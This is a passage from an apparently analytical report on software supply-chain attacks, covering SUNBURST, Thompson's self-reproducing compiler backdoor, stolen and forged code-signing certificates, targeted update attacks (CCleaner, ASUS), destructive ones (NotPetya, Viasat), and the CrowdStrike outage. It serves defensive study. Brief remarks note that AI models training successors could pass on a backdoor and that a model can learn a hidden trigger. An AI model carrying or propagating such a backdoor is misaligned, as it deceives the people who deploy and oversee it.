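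SolarWinds also missed warnings. It later identified two customer requests for help that may have been connected to SUNBURST. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but they didn't find the cause. The second request, in November 2020, didn't lead to the cause either. In each case, people were looking at suspicious activity around a product they trusted, and a flaw or misconfiguration was a more natural explanation than a backdoor shipped in the maker's own software.

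Mandia (2021) recounts in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that the discovery began in late November 2020, when his company received an alert that an employee had registered a second phone for two-factor authentication, the extra code that users enter when they log in. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye's staff followed it up and found that the employee had not registered any phone and that someone else was logging in under the employee's name.

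FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions, assigned about 100 people to investigate its own breach. It announced the breach on 8 December, before it knew how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace led to an Orion server. With no other leads left, the investigators took apart the Orion update, which FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later told senators was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. It yielded over a million lines of assembly code, a form of machine instructions that specialists can read with difficulty, and the investigators found the backdoor there.

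So a customer without the source code traced the fault to its maker, but it had a hundred experienced investigators, which few customers have. The alert also came from a network that the intruders had chosen to exploit. On thousands of other networks, SUNBURST had done little that anyone could notice. If the operators had left it dormant everywhere, they might never have registered the second phone that led to the investigation.

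FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to disable SUNBURST through one of the backdoor's own features. SUNBURST shut down permanently when it received certain answers to a domain-name lookup, and the operators had apparently used this mechanism to drop unwanted victims. It allowed a single change to disable copies of the backdoor around the world, but did not remove the intruders from networks where they already had stolen credentials or other ways in.

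### Espionage and attribution

The known purpose of the operation was espionage. On 5 January 2021, US agencies said in a joint statement, quoted by TechTarget, that the campaign was "an intelligence gathering effort" and likely Russian in origin. On 15 April, the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as the perpetrator and said the US intelligence community had high confidence in this assessment. The government also expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission and imposed sanctions, partly in response to election interference.

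Companies with their own evidence mostly supported the government's conclusion that Russia was responsible. Smith said Microsoft had substantial evidence against the Russian service and none against anyone else. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, said his company could not corroborate the attribution to Russia but had no information to suggest it was wrong. The government has not published the intelligence behind its conclusion, so outsiders cannot fully verify it.

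American officials disagreed somewhat about how to weigh the operation's potential for disruption. The White House said the SVR had gained the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. One official argued that an intruder can move from spying to disruption "at the blink of an eye", faster than a defender can react. Senator Marco Rubio agreed that a disruptive operation on this scale could have caused chaos, but cautioned that everything known at the time indicated an intelligence operation. The list of commands in SUNBURST supports the claim that the intruders could have disrupted systems. Rubio's view is consistent with what they actually did, since there is no public evidence that they tried to disrupt their victims' machines or use them as a force of their own.

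### A compiler that inserts its own backdoor

SUNSPOT gave an unmodified compiler a tampered source file. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a deeper attack in which the compiler itself is compromised and inserts a backdoor even when every source file is clean.

Thompson's argument depends on compilers being programs themselves, often written in the language they translate. Programmers therefore use an older C compiler to build a new one. Thompson used a small example to show what can pass from one to the next. C programmers write \v for a character called the vertical tab, which has the numerical code 11. The first time somebody adds this symbol to the compiler, the source has to give the number 11. Once that compiler has been built, the programmer can rewrite the source to say only that \v means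 \v, because the working compiler already contains the value. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler will still have it.

A backdoor can persist in the same way. An attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the source of the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both changes into the result. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original clean source. If *M* is the installed malicious compiler, then

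*M*(login source) = login program with a secret password,

*M*(compiler source) = *M*,

and for every other program *M* gives the same result as an honest compiler. The second line is what makes the attack last. Someone who suspects the compiler and rebuilds it from clean source has to use *M* to do so, and gets *M* back. For this to work the inserted code must be able to reproduce itself, and Thompson began his lecture by showing that a program can print its own source in full.

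He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a program whose origins they don't trust. He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or even a processor's microcode, and would be harder to find at each lower level. He had got the idea from a US Air Force study of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

SUNSPOT was much easier to remove than Thompson's compiler backdoor would be. It had to stay on the build server and repeat the swap at every build, so new builds of Orion were clean once the intruders removed it. Thompson's backdoor would outlast the intruder's access, because the developers would themselves copy it into each new compiler. AI models that help train their successors might pass on a backdoor in a similar way.

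The two attacks also call for different checks. After the intrusion, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. This comparison would reveal a tool like SUNSPOT in one of the three. If all three used the same compiler and it inserted a backdoor, the resulting programs would still match, bit for bit if the build were reproducible. Detecting that backdoor requires a second, independent compiler, as in diverse double-compiling.

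Thompson's method can fail, however, because the malicious compiler has to recognise its two targets, which programmers keep changing. If they rewrite the login program heavily enough, the compiler may no longer recognise it and will compile it without a backdoor. If they rewrite the compiler itself, the backdoor may fail to copy itself into the next version and disappear undetected. The attacker can use looser patterns to survive more changes, but these may alter the wrong program and cause the kind of error that the SUNSPOT developers worked hard to avoid.

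## Stolen code-signing keys

SolarWinds unknowingly signed the intruders' backdoor during its own build process, so they didn't need the company's private key. Someone who steals a software maker's key can write a program on their own computer and sign it there, without access to the maker's build system. Computers that trust the maker's signature will accept the program as the maker's, and the maker will have no record of it.

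### A signature without a delivery route

The value of a stolen key depends on how machines treat signed software. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, included drivers, which are low-level programs that normally operate hardware. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Why steal digital certificates* (2010), the attackers signed these drivers with a stolen certificate so that Windows would install them without a warning and a user who checked the certificate would see nothing suspicious. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) adds that antivirus programs often do not scan signed files, and that a machine may install an update automatically if it has the same certificate as the program already there. For the navigation company's vehicles, automatic installation would matter most, because the people driving them would not have to approve the update.

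A thief with the signing key still has to deliver the signed file. The vehicles check the maker's update server for new versions, so the thief must either put the file on that server or impersonate it. An intruder who controls the server but lacks the key will fail, because the vehicles will download the file and then reject it. Capturing an update channel with a stolen key therefore usually takes two intrusions, while tampering with the build takes only one, because the maker then signs and delivers the file itself.

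One of the Stuxnet drivers carried the valid signature of JMicron, a Taiwanese hardware company, but was apparently barely distributed. Securelist looked for the program that should have installed it and found none, and Kaspersky had detected the driver on customers' machines only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine.

### Stuxnet, Bit9 and Nvidia

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's goal as reprogramming the controllers that run industrial equipment and hiding the changes from the operators. Most analysts believe the target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The signed drivers helped only with the first stage, by hiding the worm's files on Windows computers.

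Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin date the earliest known version of Stuxnet to June 2009, when its driver was still unsigned. A driver signed in the name of Realtek, a large Taiwanese chip maker, followed in January 2010. The worm was therefore already spreading, by USB drive among other routes, half a year before it had a signature. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010, and the certification authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. A driver with JMicron's signature turned up the next day, so the attackers still had another key after the revocation.

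WeLiveSecurity's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) matched the second certificate to one on JMicron's genuine drivers, so the attackers had stolen it rather than obtained a new one under JMicron's name. Nobody has publicly established how the keys left the two companies. People at the time suspected malware or an insider, and both companies had offices in the same industrial park.

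In February 2013 Bit9, an American security company, disclosed that intruders had signed malware with one of its certificates, and that the malware had been found at three of its customers. Bit9's product blocked every program except those on an approved list, but it accepted Bit9's own signature, so the signed malware could get past it.

In 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ published data it had stolen from the chip maker Nvidia, including two expired code-signing certificates and their private keys. Other people soon used them to sign hacking tools. Windows still accepted some drivers with expired certificates so that old hardware would keep working. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) lists the theft with Stuxnet among notable thefts of private keys, though the Nvidia theft was not part of an attack on a particular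 target. Anyone can use a published key, whereas the XZ backdoor worked only for someone who held the attacker's own key.

### Fraud, forgery and genuine signatures on the wrong file

An impostor can also obtain a certificate in a company's name. The company's own key is still safe in that case, so replacing it would not help. In 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of Microsoft Corporation to someone who falsely claimed to work there.

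In April 2026 attackers got certificates from DigiCert, a large certification authority, without passing its identity checks. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) describes how they used a support chat to send staff a malicious program disguised as a screenshot, which infected two support machines. From there the attackers could read the codes in customers' accounts for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Anyone with such a code and an approved order could collect the certificate. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attackers. It contained the first infected machine within a day but missed the second for almost two weeks. The company called itself "lucky" that an outside researcher had reported the misuse.

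The authors of Flame, a spying program discovered in the Middle East in 2012, forged a signature. They exploited MD5, an old hash function. Because a signature covers only a document's hash, it also fits any other document with the same hash. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different beginnings, *P* and *P*′, and computes endings *S* and *S*′ such that

MD5(*P* + *S*) = MD5(*P*′ + *S*′),

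where + means joining the two pieces. Flame's authors prepared one harmless certificate that a Microsoft licensing service would sign automatically, and another that could sign code. They then moved Microsoft's signature from the first to the second. With it, Flame could pass as a file from Windows Update, and an infected computer could pose as the update server for its neighbours on a local network, which solved the delivery problem as well. No amount of care with the private key would have prevented this. Zhao and colleagues consider such forgeries largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could change that, depending on which algorithms they affect.

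Attackers can also get the rightful owner to sign a compromised file, as happened at SolarWinds. Induc, malware found in 2009, did this automatically. Much as in Thompson's attack, it altered files that the compiler for the Delphi programming language used, so developers built the malware into their own programs, then signed and shipped them. Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which had the Delphi compiler. They conclude that each infected developer machine led to an average of 517 infections, although this assumes that all the infections started with those 180.

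Attackers can sometimes misuse a signed program without obtaining a new signature. ScreenConnect, a remote-control program made by ConnectWise, stored its server's address in a part of the file that the signature did not protect. According to Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain*, attackers put in their own server's address and offered the program on a fake website as a financial company's app, and ConnectWise's signature remained valid. A machine that takes commands over a network is exposed in the same way if the signature on its software covers the code but not the settings that determine whose commands it follows.

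### How common signed malware is

For their 2017 study, Kim and colleagues used antivirus records from 10.9 million computers running Symantec's products. They removed adware and similar nuisances and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus engines flagged as malicious. This left 325 signed files, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. Lowering the threshold to five engines would have raised the number of correctly signed files from 189 to 1,136.

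To tell theft from fraud, the researchers checked what else each certificate had signed. A stolen certificate will have signed both its owner's harmless programs and the thief's malicious ones, whereas an impostor has no reason to sign anything harmless. By this test, thieves had probably compromised 72 certificates, and impostors had obtained 27 by deceiving certification authorities. Eight owners of apparently stolen certificates answered the researchers' emails, and five of them had not known about the abuse. One said that all its developers had access to the machines that stored the keys.

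Certificate authorities had revoked only 15% of the stolen certificates, compared with 41% of those obtained by identity theft and four of the five issued to shell companies. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because legitimate software usually depends on a stolen certificate, whereas revoking a shell company's certificate harms nobody else.

In *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim, Kwon and colleagues measured how long revocation takes by downloading 215 lists of revoked certificates every day for about five months to see when each new entry appeared. For the 254 certificates they could match to malware, revocation came an average of 171 days after the malware was first detected. The median was 38 days; a few very slow cases raised the average. The sample excluded certificates that had not been revoked, so the figures understate how long users were exposed.

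The team also estimated how many abused certificates had gone unnoticed, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two independent catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals, and *p* animals are in both, the whole population is about

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *p*.

The two "catches" were Symantec's records and those of VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. The team estimated that at least 1,000 to 1,800 unrevoked certificates were being used to sign malware at any one time, on average 2.7 times the number found in the two sources combined. Security companies share their samples, which makes *p* too large and the estimate too low.

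Even a prompt revocation may not reach the user. When Windows could not check whether a certificate had been revoked, it ran the program without a warning. Thirteen of the lists of revoked certificates were unreachable throughout the study, and the domain name of one was for sale.

Zhao and colleagues presented a much larger study in February 2026. They collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, mostly from a security company, and traced them to 43,286 certificates. About 1.3 million of the files were outright malware. Most of these had crude signatures that Windows would reject, often copied from other programs, but 228,206 were signed with certificates from public authorities. Those authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates involved, compared with 24% in the 2017 study, and more than 91,000 of the files still passed Microsoft's signature check.

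The new study identified only 284 certificates as stolen, but this count is weak evidence of how common theft is, because the study relied mainly on the reasons certificate authorities gave for revocation, and they rarely gave any. Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, compared with 25 days when the attacker had used a company's identity to get a certificate. Most stolen certificates were also still being used to sign harmless software, which suggests that their owners had not noticed the theft.

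Some abused certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation list, and Windows expects it to use the intermediate certificate that issued the abused one. When the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that certificate's key, which leaves it unable to sign a new list. The signature on malware time-stamped before the expiry then stays valid indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues call these unrevocable certificates "ghost certificates" and found 3,789 of them, 39% of the abused certificates that were still unrevoked.

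All three studies covered Windows malware that antivirus companies had caught, so they are better evidence about criminals than about careful state operations. None of the studies measured thefts of the keys that protect device firmware.

### OpenAI's Mac certificate

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about a signing key that had been exposed but probably not stolen. On 31 March attackers hijacked the account of a maintainer of Axios, a library that many programs use to exchange data over the web. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers published two backdoored versions, and that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. That month, other attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library used in AI software.

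OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated workflow for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. It also had the credentials for notarisation, an Apple check that an app must pass before Macs will open it by default.

OpenAI traced the incident to two configuration errors. The workflow identified a component by a floating tag, a label that can be moved to different code, instead of by the hash of a fixed version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted one that had just been published. Waiting even a few days would probably have given someone else time to find the backdoor.

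The company concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, based on the order of the workflow's steps and when it loaded the certificate. It found no sign that anyone had altered its software, accessed user data or signed malware in its name. It still treated the certificate as compromised, hired outside investigators, released new versions of the apps signed with a new certificate and checked every notarisation made with the old one.

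OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate immediately, because revoking it would have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. On 10 April it gave users until 8 May to update, after which older versions would get no more support and might stop working. It could wait because it had blocked new notarisations under the old certificate, so Macs would by default block a fake app signed with it. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

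Five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced a second certificate replacement. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware in another library had infected two employees' devices and taken credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates. Since the Axios incident, the company had been introducing a minimum package age and other safeguards, but those two devices did not have them yet. Mac users had until 12 June to update again.

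These certificates authenticated the apps, while the models behind ChatGPT run on OpenAI's servers. A thief could have used the certificates to make a convincing fake app but not to change a model.

### When revocation disables the owner's own machines

Revoking a certificate does not affect programs time-stamped before the revocation's effective date. To block all the malware a thief has signed, the certificate authority must therefore set that date no later than the thief's first signature. This also invalidates every genuine program the software maker has signed with the same certificate since that date, and the number of these programs grows the longer the theft goes unnoticed.

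A certificate authority that doesn't know when a signing key was stolen can revoke the certificate from the day it was issued, which invalidates everything signed with it. In a 2018 study, Kim and colleagues found that authorities had chosen a later date for 83% of revoked certificates. The team could check 891 of these cases against malware, and in 45 of them the date was too late, so some malware stayed valid. Zhao and colleagues found the same mistake in 24% of the revocations they checked.

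In 2010, VeriSign had to decide whether to revoke the Realtek certificate used to sign a Stuxnet driver. Securelist argued that recalling it "simply isn't feasible", because so much of Realtek's software would become unusable. VeriSign revoked it anyway and, according to Kim and colleagues, set the effective date to when the driver was signed, which also invalidated programs Realtek signed after that date. Yet Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* warned that Windows would still load the driver without a warning, and that revocation would only stop the attackers from signing more malware.

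Withdrawing trust by mistake can be just as disruptive. At the end of April 2026, an update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus program wrongly identified DigiCert's root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows machines. Trust in all of DigiCert's other certificates depends on these root certificates. VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* reports that Microsoft had added the detections in response to reports of compromised certificates. A further update fixed the error, but it would have helped only machines that could still receive and install it.

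Revoking a stolen key could disrupt an armed fleet far more than it disrupts desktop apps. A vehicle that checks its software's signature at startup may not start if its owner has revoked the only key it trusts, perhaps in the middle of a war. Commanders would have a strong reason to delay revocation, and meanwhile the vehicles would accept any software the thief could deliver. The vehicles would also lack a second check like Apple's unless somebody had built one in. But a military can recall vehicles to a depot and load a new key by hand, and a thief may find it hard to reach a closed military network.

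Replacing the key remotely is also risky, because the vehicles will normally accept a new key only in an update signed with the old one, and the thief can sign such an update too. A thief who can also deliver updates to the vehicles could therefore install their own key first and lock the owner out, unless the design requires several keyholders to approve a key change.

An enemy that just wanted to stop the fleet might only need to publish the stolen key, as Lapsus$ did with Nvidia's. The owner would then have to choose between grounding the vehicles and operating them with a key that anyone could use.

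## How far a malicious update spreads

An intruder who can get machines to accept a malicious update still has to decide how many to affect. Spies usually want a few particular machines and try to leave the rest undisturbed, as in the CCleaner (2017) and ASUS (2018) attacks. Someone who wants to do damage may try to hit as many machines as possible before anyone reacts, as in the NotPetya (2017) and Viasat (2022) attacks. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 shows how fast a fault can spread when nobody intends it to.

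### Forty computers out of 2.27 million

CCleaner is a popular program that removes unneeded files from Windows computers. The antivirus company Avast bought its maker, Piriform, on 18 July 2017. According to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), intruders had put malware on Piriform's build server sometime between 11 March and 4 July, so the company itself built and distributed the backdoor, as SolarWinds later did. The compromised version came out on 15 August, and no security company detected it for four weeks.

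Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) puts the number of affected users at 2.27 million. Some news stories had implied two billion, which was CCleaner's total number of downloads. Far fewer users were affected because the intruders had altered only the 32-bit Windows edition and a smaller cloud edition.

The backdoor collected each computer's name, its network's domain name and lists of its installed and running programs, and sent them to the attackers' server. Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, examined a copy of that server's files. A script compared each reporting computer with lists of domain names, internet addresses and machine names, and sent a second program only to computers that matched. The lists named large technology companies, including Cisco. The operators could edit the lists at any time and had done so.

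Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) shows, from an almost complete copy of the attackers' database, that 1,646,536 computers contacted the server and 40 of them, about one in 41,000, received the second program. The SolarWinds intruders exploited a far larger share of their victims, although those figures count organisations, not computers. Avast found no third program on the 40 machines, but it believes the attackers meant to install ShadowPad, a remote-control toolkit it found on four of Piriform's computers.

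Even this selective attack took regular work from its operators, who logged in to the server 83 times, mostly on weekdays. The server handled 5.7 million connections in about a month. Avast suspects that it ran out of disk space on 10 September, which forced the operators to rebuild their database.

Avast at first told customers that the second program never ran, based on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also had its antivirus software. If the attackers had picked their 40 computers at random, about 12 would have been in that group. But they picked large companies, which may have used other security products, or the second program may have escaped detection. Either way, data from hundreds of thousands of ordinary users did not reveal the attack on those 40 computers.

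### A target list inside the update

In the attack on the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS, the intruders built the selection of targets into the update itself. ASUS Live Update, which comes pre-installed on most of the company's computers, fetches new drivers, firmware and applications. Between June and November 2018, ASUS's official servers delivered backdoored versions of the program. More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software installed one, and Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) estimates that the total may be over a million. ASUS (2019) mentioned only "a small number of devices", which is hard to reconcile with the count from one antivirus company's users unless ASUS meant the chosen targets.

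The backdoor read each network adapter's MAC address, a hardware number that is normally unique. It hashed each address with MD5 and looked for the result in a list inside the file. If it found a match, it downloaded another program from the attackers' server. On every other computer, it wrote a small settings file and did nothing else. Securelist found 230 variants with 14 different lists, which together covered more than 600 addresses. Some adapters share an address, including a virtual one that VMware software creates, so the attackers paired such entries with the address of the computer's real network card to avoid targeting the wrong person.

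The ASUS backdoor contacted its server only from targeted computers, so monitoring anyone else's network would have revealed nothing. This made it quieter than the CCleaner attack, in which every computer with the malicious version contacted the attackers' server. The CCleaner attackers could no longer deliver anything once Avast and the police had taken down that server on 15 September 2017. However, the ASUS attackers had to know their targets' MAC addresses beforehand and ship a new file whenever the list changed. Anyone who obtained the files could also study the list. Hashing protected it only weakly, because a MAC address is short enough for a computer to try the possibilities, and Securelist recovered every address.

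The attackers altered an ASUS program from March 2015 and signed it with two genuine ASUS certificates, so they could sign malicious updates as well as deliver them. ASUS had used the same certificates on at least 3,000 legitimate files, which made revoking them difficult. It was still signing new software with one of them a month after Kaspersky's warning. Two users had asked on Reddit in June and September 2018 about odd, unnamed "critical" updates, and an ASUS representative advised one of them to run a virus scan. Kaspersky discovered the backdoor on 29 January 2019, after the attack had ended.

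An intruder could select military vehicles by serial number in the same way, affecting one unit while every other vehicle with the same software behaved normally.

### NotPetya and the tax software

According to Cisco Talos (2017), 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, an accounting program that exchanges data with the country's tax systems. The antivirus company ESET (2017) examined all of M.E.Doc's 2017 updates and found a backdoor in three, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June.

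The M.E.Doc backdoor collected the official registration number of every organisation whose accounts were on the computer, so the attackers could tell exactly which organisations they had reached. It hid this information in M.E.Doc's normal requests to the maker's update server and checked the server's replies for commands every two minutes. SUNBURST and the CCleaner backdoor contacted servers that belonged to the attackers, so defenders could look for those connections. With M.E.Doc, an administrator watching the network would have seen an accounting program requesting updates from its maker.

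On 27 June 2017, someone with a stolen administrator's password logged in to M.E.Doc's update server and changed its settings to forward requests to a machine the attackers controlled. That machine's replies delivered NotPetya, a program that encrypted files and hard drives and demanded a $300 ransom. Its design made recovery very unlikely even for those who paid. The server's logs record the first forwarded request at 9:11 UTC and the last at 12:31, after which the attackers restored the original settings. Cisco Talos saw no new organisation infected outside those three hours and 20 minutes.

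Once inside a network, NotPetya spread without further use of the update server. It used flaws in Windows and legitimate administration tools to reach computers that had never run M.E.Doc. An early Cisco Talos analysis found no sign that it searched the wider internet for victims, but it still spread abroad because international companies had often linked their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in the country. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an ESET estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, and reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million.

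The Heritage Valley hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The indictment accuses six Russian military intelligence officers of this attack and others. The White House had already blamed the Russian military in 2018, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine.

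The attackers could have used the registration numbers to spare particular organisations when they delivered the malware. Once NotPetya began copying itself between computers, they could no longer do this. Someone who wants to control a fleet has good reason to avoid self-spreading malware, because it may reach machines they need or set off an alarm somewhere unexpected.

Cisco Talos pointed out that by launching the attack, the attackers also gave up their ability to run any program they liked at most Ukrainian businesses. It judged with moderate confidence that they would not have done so unless they had similar access elsewhere or could easily get it. ESET publicly described the backdoor a week after the attack, whereas SUNBURST, a spying tool, went undiscovered for about nine months.

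Attackers who keep a backdoor in reserve risk losing it if a clean update replaces it. On 18 May 2017 the attackers had used M.E.Doc to deliver other ransomware, which infected surprisingly few computers. ESET hypothesizes that M.E.Doc's release of a clean version on 17 May took them by surprise, and that most users had installed it before the attackers sent the ransomware.

### Satellite modems and management commands

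On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that customers used to reach the internet through KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN device, which controlled remote access to an internal network. From there, the attackers reached the systems for managing customers' modems and sent commands to many modems at once.

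Soon after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay connected. Staff tried to force these modems offline, but more kept appearing. Over 45 minutes from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network and did not try to reconnect. Commands sent to the modems had overwritten data in their flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

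Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) doubted in *AcidRain* that ordinary commands could do this. They suggested that the attackers had used the management system to push out a destructive program, and identified a likely candidate, which they named AcidRain. Viasat then confirmed that a management command had run this program on the modems. The researchers called the operation a supply-chain attack, while Viasat maintained that it had no evidence of tampering with its firmware or normal update process. Both descriptions fit the facts, because a command that makes a modem run a new program can have the same effect as an update. A signature check that covers only official updates will not stop such a command.

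AcidRain crudely tried every likely storage device name in turn, so its developers either did not know the modems well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment. This supports the view that disabling machines takes little knowledge of them, though another part of the attack required more. CyberScoop quotes Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, as saying the attackers used "highly technical knowledge of our network" to keep particular terminals from reconnecting.

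The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine and a substantial number elsewhere, but only in the section that served consumers. Government customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service. CyberScoop reported that Ukraine relied on KA-SAT to command troops, which is consistent with Viasat's account if Ukrainian forces used the consumer service. American and Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. In Germany, the operators of 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor or control them remotely, but the turbines still worked because the attackers had cut only the link to them.

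A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks because that was the quickest way to get many customers back online.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a measure of reach

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion, and the company frequently sends it new data on what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update of this kind at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file had passed the company's automated checks despite the defect, and it crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

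Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. If all of them received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it, the update reached an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. The affected devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other organisations that run critical services, so the number of machines understates the disruption.

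Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had, because many of them crashed before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a manual workaround for these machines. According to GeekWire, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again by the afternoon of 29 July, California time. That was nearly 11 days after the withdrawal, roughly 200 times as long as the faulty file had been available.

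The difference arose because delivery was automatic, while repair often needed a person at the machine. Most of CrowdStrike's customers had their computers in offices, airports and data centres, where staff could reach them. The owner of an armed fleet might have to send technicians to vehicles across a war zone. An intruder could also deliberately create this problem by disabling the part of the software that fetches updates.

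The table compares the outage with the four attacks. The second column mixes computers, companies and modems, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Case | Known reach | Period of delivery or disruption | Selection | Aim or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner | 2.27 million users | About four weeks | Server sent a second program to 40 computers | Probably espionage |
| ASUS | Over 57,000 users, perhaps over a million | June to November 2018 | List of more than 600 hardware addresses in the update | Probably espionage |
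| NotPetya | Over 2,000 companies in Ukraine, others abroad | 3 hours 20 minutes | Little once it was spreading inside networks | Destruction |
| Viasat | Tens of thousands of modems | About 45 minutes for the main loss | One section of the network | Disruption |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes | Certain versions of the software | Accident |

The two selective attacks could continue for weeks or months because they had no visible effect on most of the people they reached. The destructive attacks caused obvious damage at once, so they had to do most of it before anyone could respond, and automatic delivery made that possible. CrowdStrike's engineers knew their own product and faced no attacker, yet they needed more than an hour to respond. Viasat's staff were already dealing with an attack when most of the modems went offline.

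### A staged release, worked through

After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in batches, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. To see how much this can help, suppose the navigation company has 10,000 vehicles and updates them over four days. The new version reaches 100 vehicles by the end of the first day, 1,000 by the second, 5,000 by the third and all 10,000 by the fourth. Each day there is a 50% chance that someone notices a fault and stops the rollout at that day's stage.

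The rollout then stops at 100 vehicles with probability 1/2. It stops at 1,000 with probability 1/4, since the fault must escape notice on the first day and come to light on the second, and at 5,000 with probability 1/8. In the remaining 1/8 of cases it reaches every vehicle, whether or not someone notices on the fourth day. The expected number of vehicles reached is

½ × 100 + ¼ × 1,000 + ⅛ × 5,000 + ⅛ × 10,000 = 50 + 250 + 625 + 1,250 = 2,175.

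Sending the update to the whole fleet at once would have reached 10,000 vehicles, so the stages prevent about 78% of the damage on average. Half of the rollouts stop at 100 vehicles, but one in eight reaches the whole fleet, and those account for more than half of the expected number of vehicles reached.

The result depends heavily on how visible the fault is. The expected number falls to 235 if the daily chance of noticing the fault is 90%, and rises to 7,795 if the chance is 10%. An error like CrowdStrike's, which crashes machines as soon as it arrives, would probably not spread far beyond the first 100.

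Now suppose that an intruder has written the payload to do nothing until every vehicle has the update. A staged release tests how the first machines behave, and here they behave normally on all four days, so the chance of stopping the rollout is zero and the update reaches all 10,000 vehicles. SUNBURST stayed dormant for about two weeks, several times the length of this rollout. The company could wait a month between stages, but the intruder could set a longer delay or use an event instead of a date as the trigger, and an AI model can learn such a trigger in training. Long waits between stages would also delay genuine security fixes for most of the fleet.

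A selective payload can get through the stages without lying dormant until they finish. If it acts on only 40 of the 10,000 vehicles, and the company picks the first 100 at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 40 is among them. Even if one is, a single vehicle behaving oddly looks like it has a broken part.

The calculation assumes that people can find a hidden function only by seeing it act. In practice, someone might inspect the file or notice a side effect, as happened when the XZ backdoor slowed down logins. Waiting gives people more time to find the payload and makes it more likely that a routine update will remove it before it acts, as apparently happened to the M.E.Doc attackers. If the chance of removal were 20% each month, the payload would have only about a 26% chance of surviving for six months. An intruder who still controlled the build could put it back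 into each new version.

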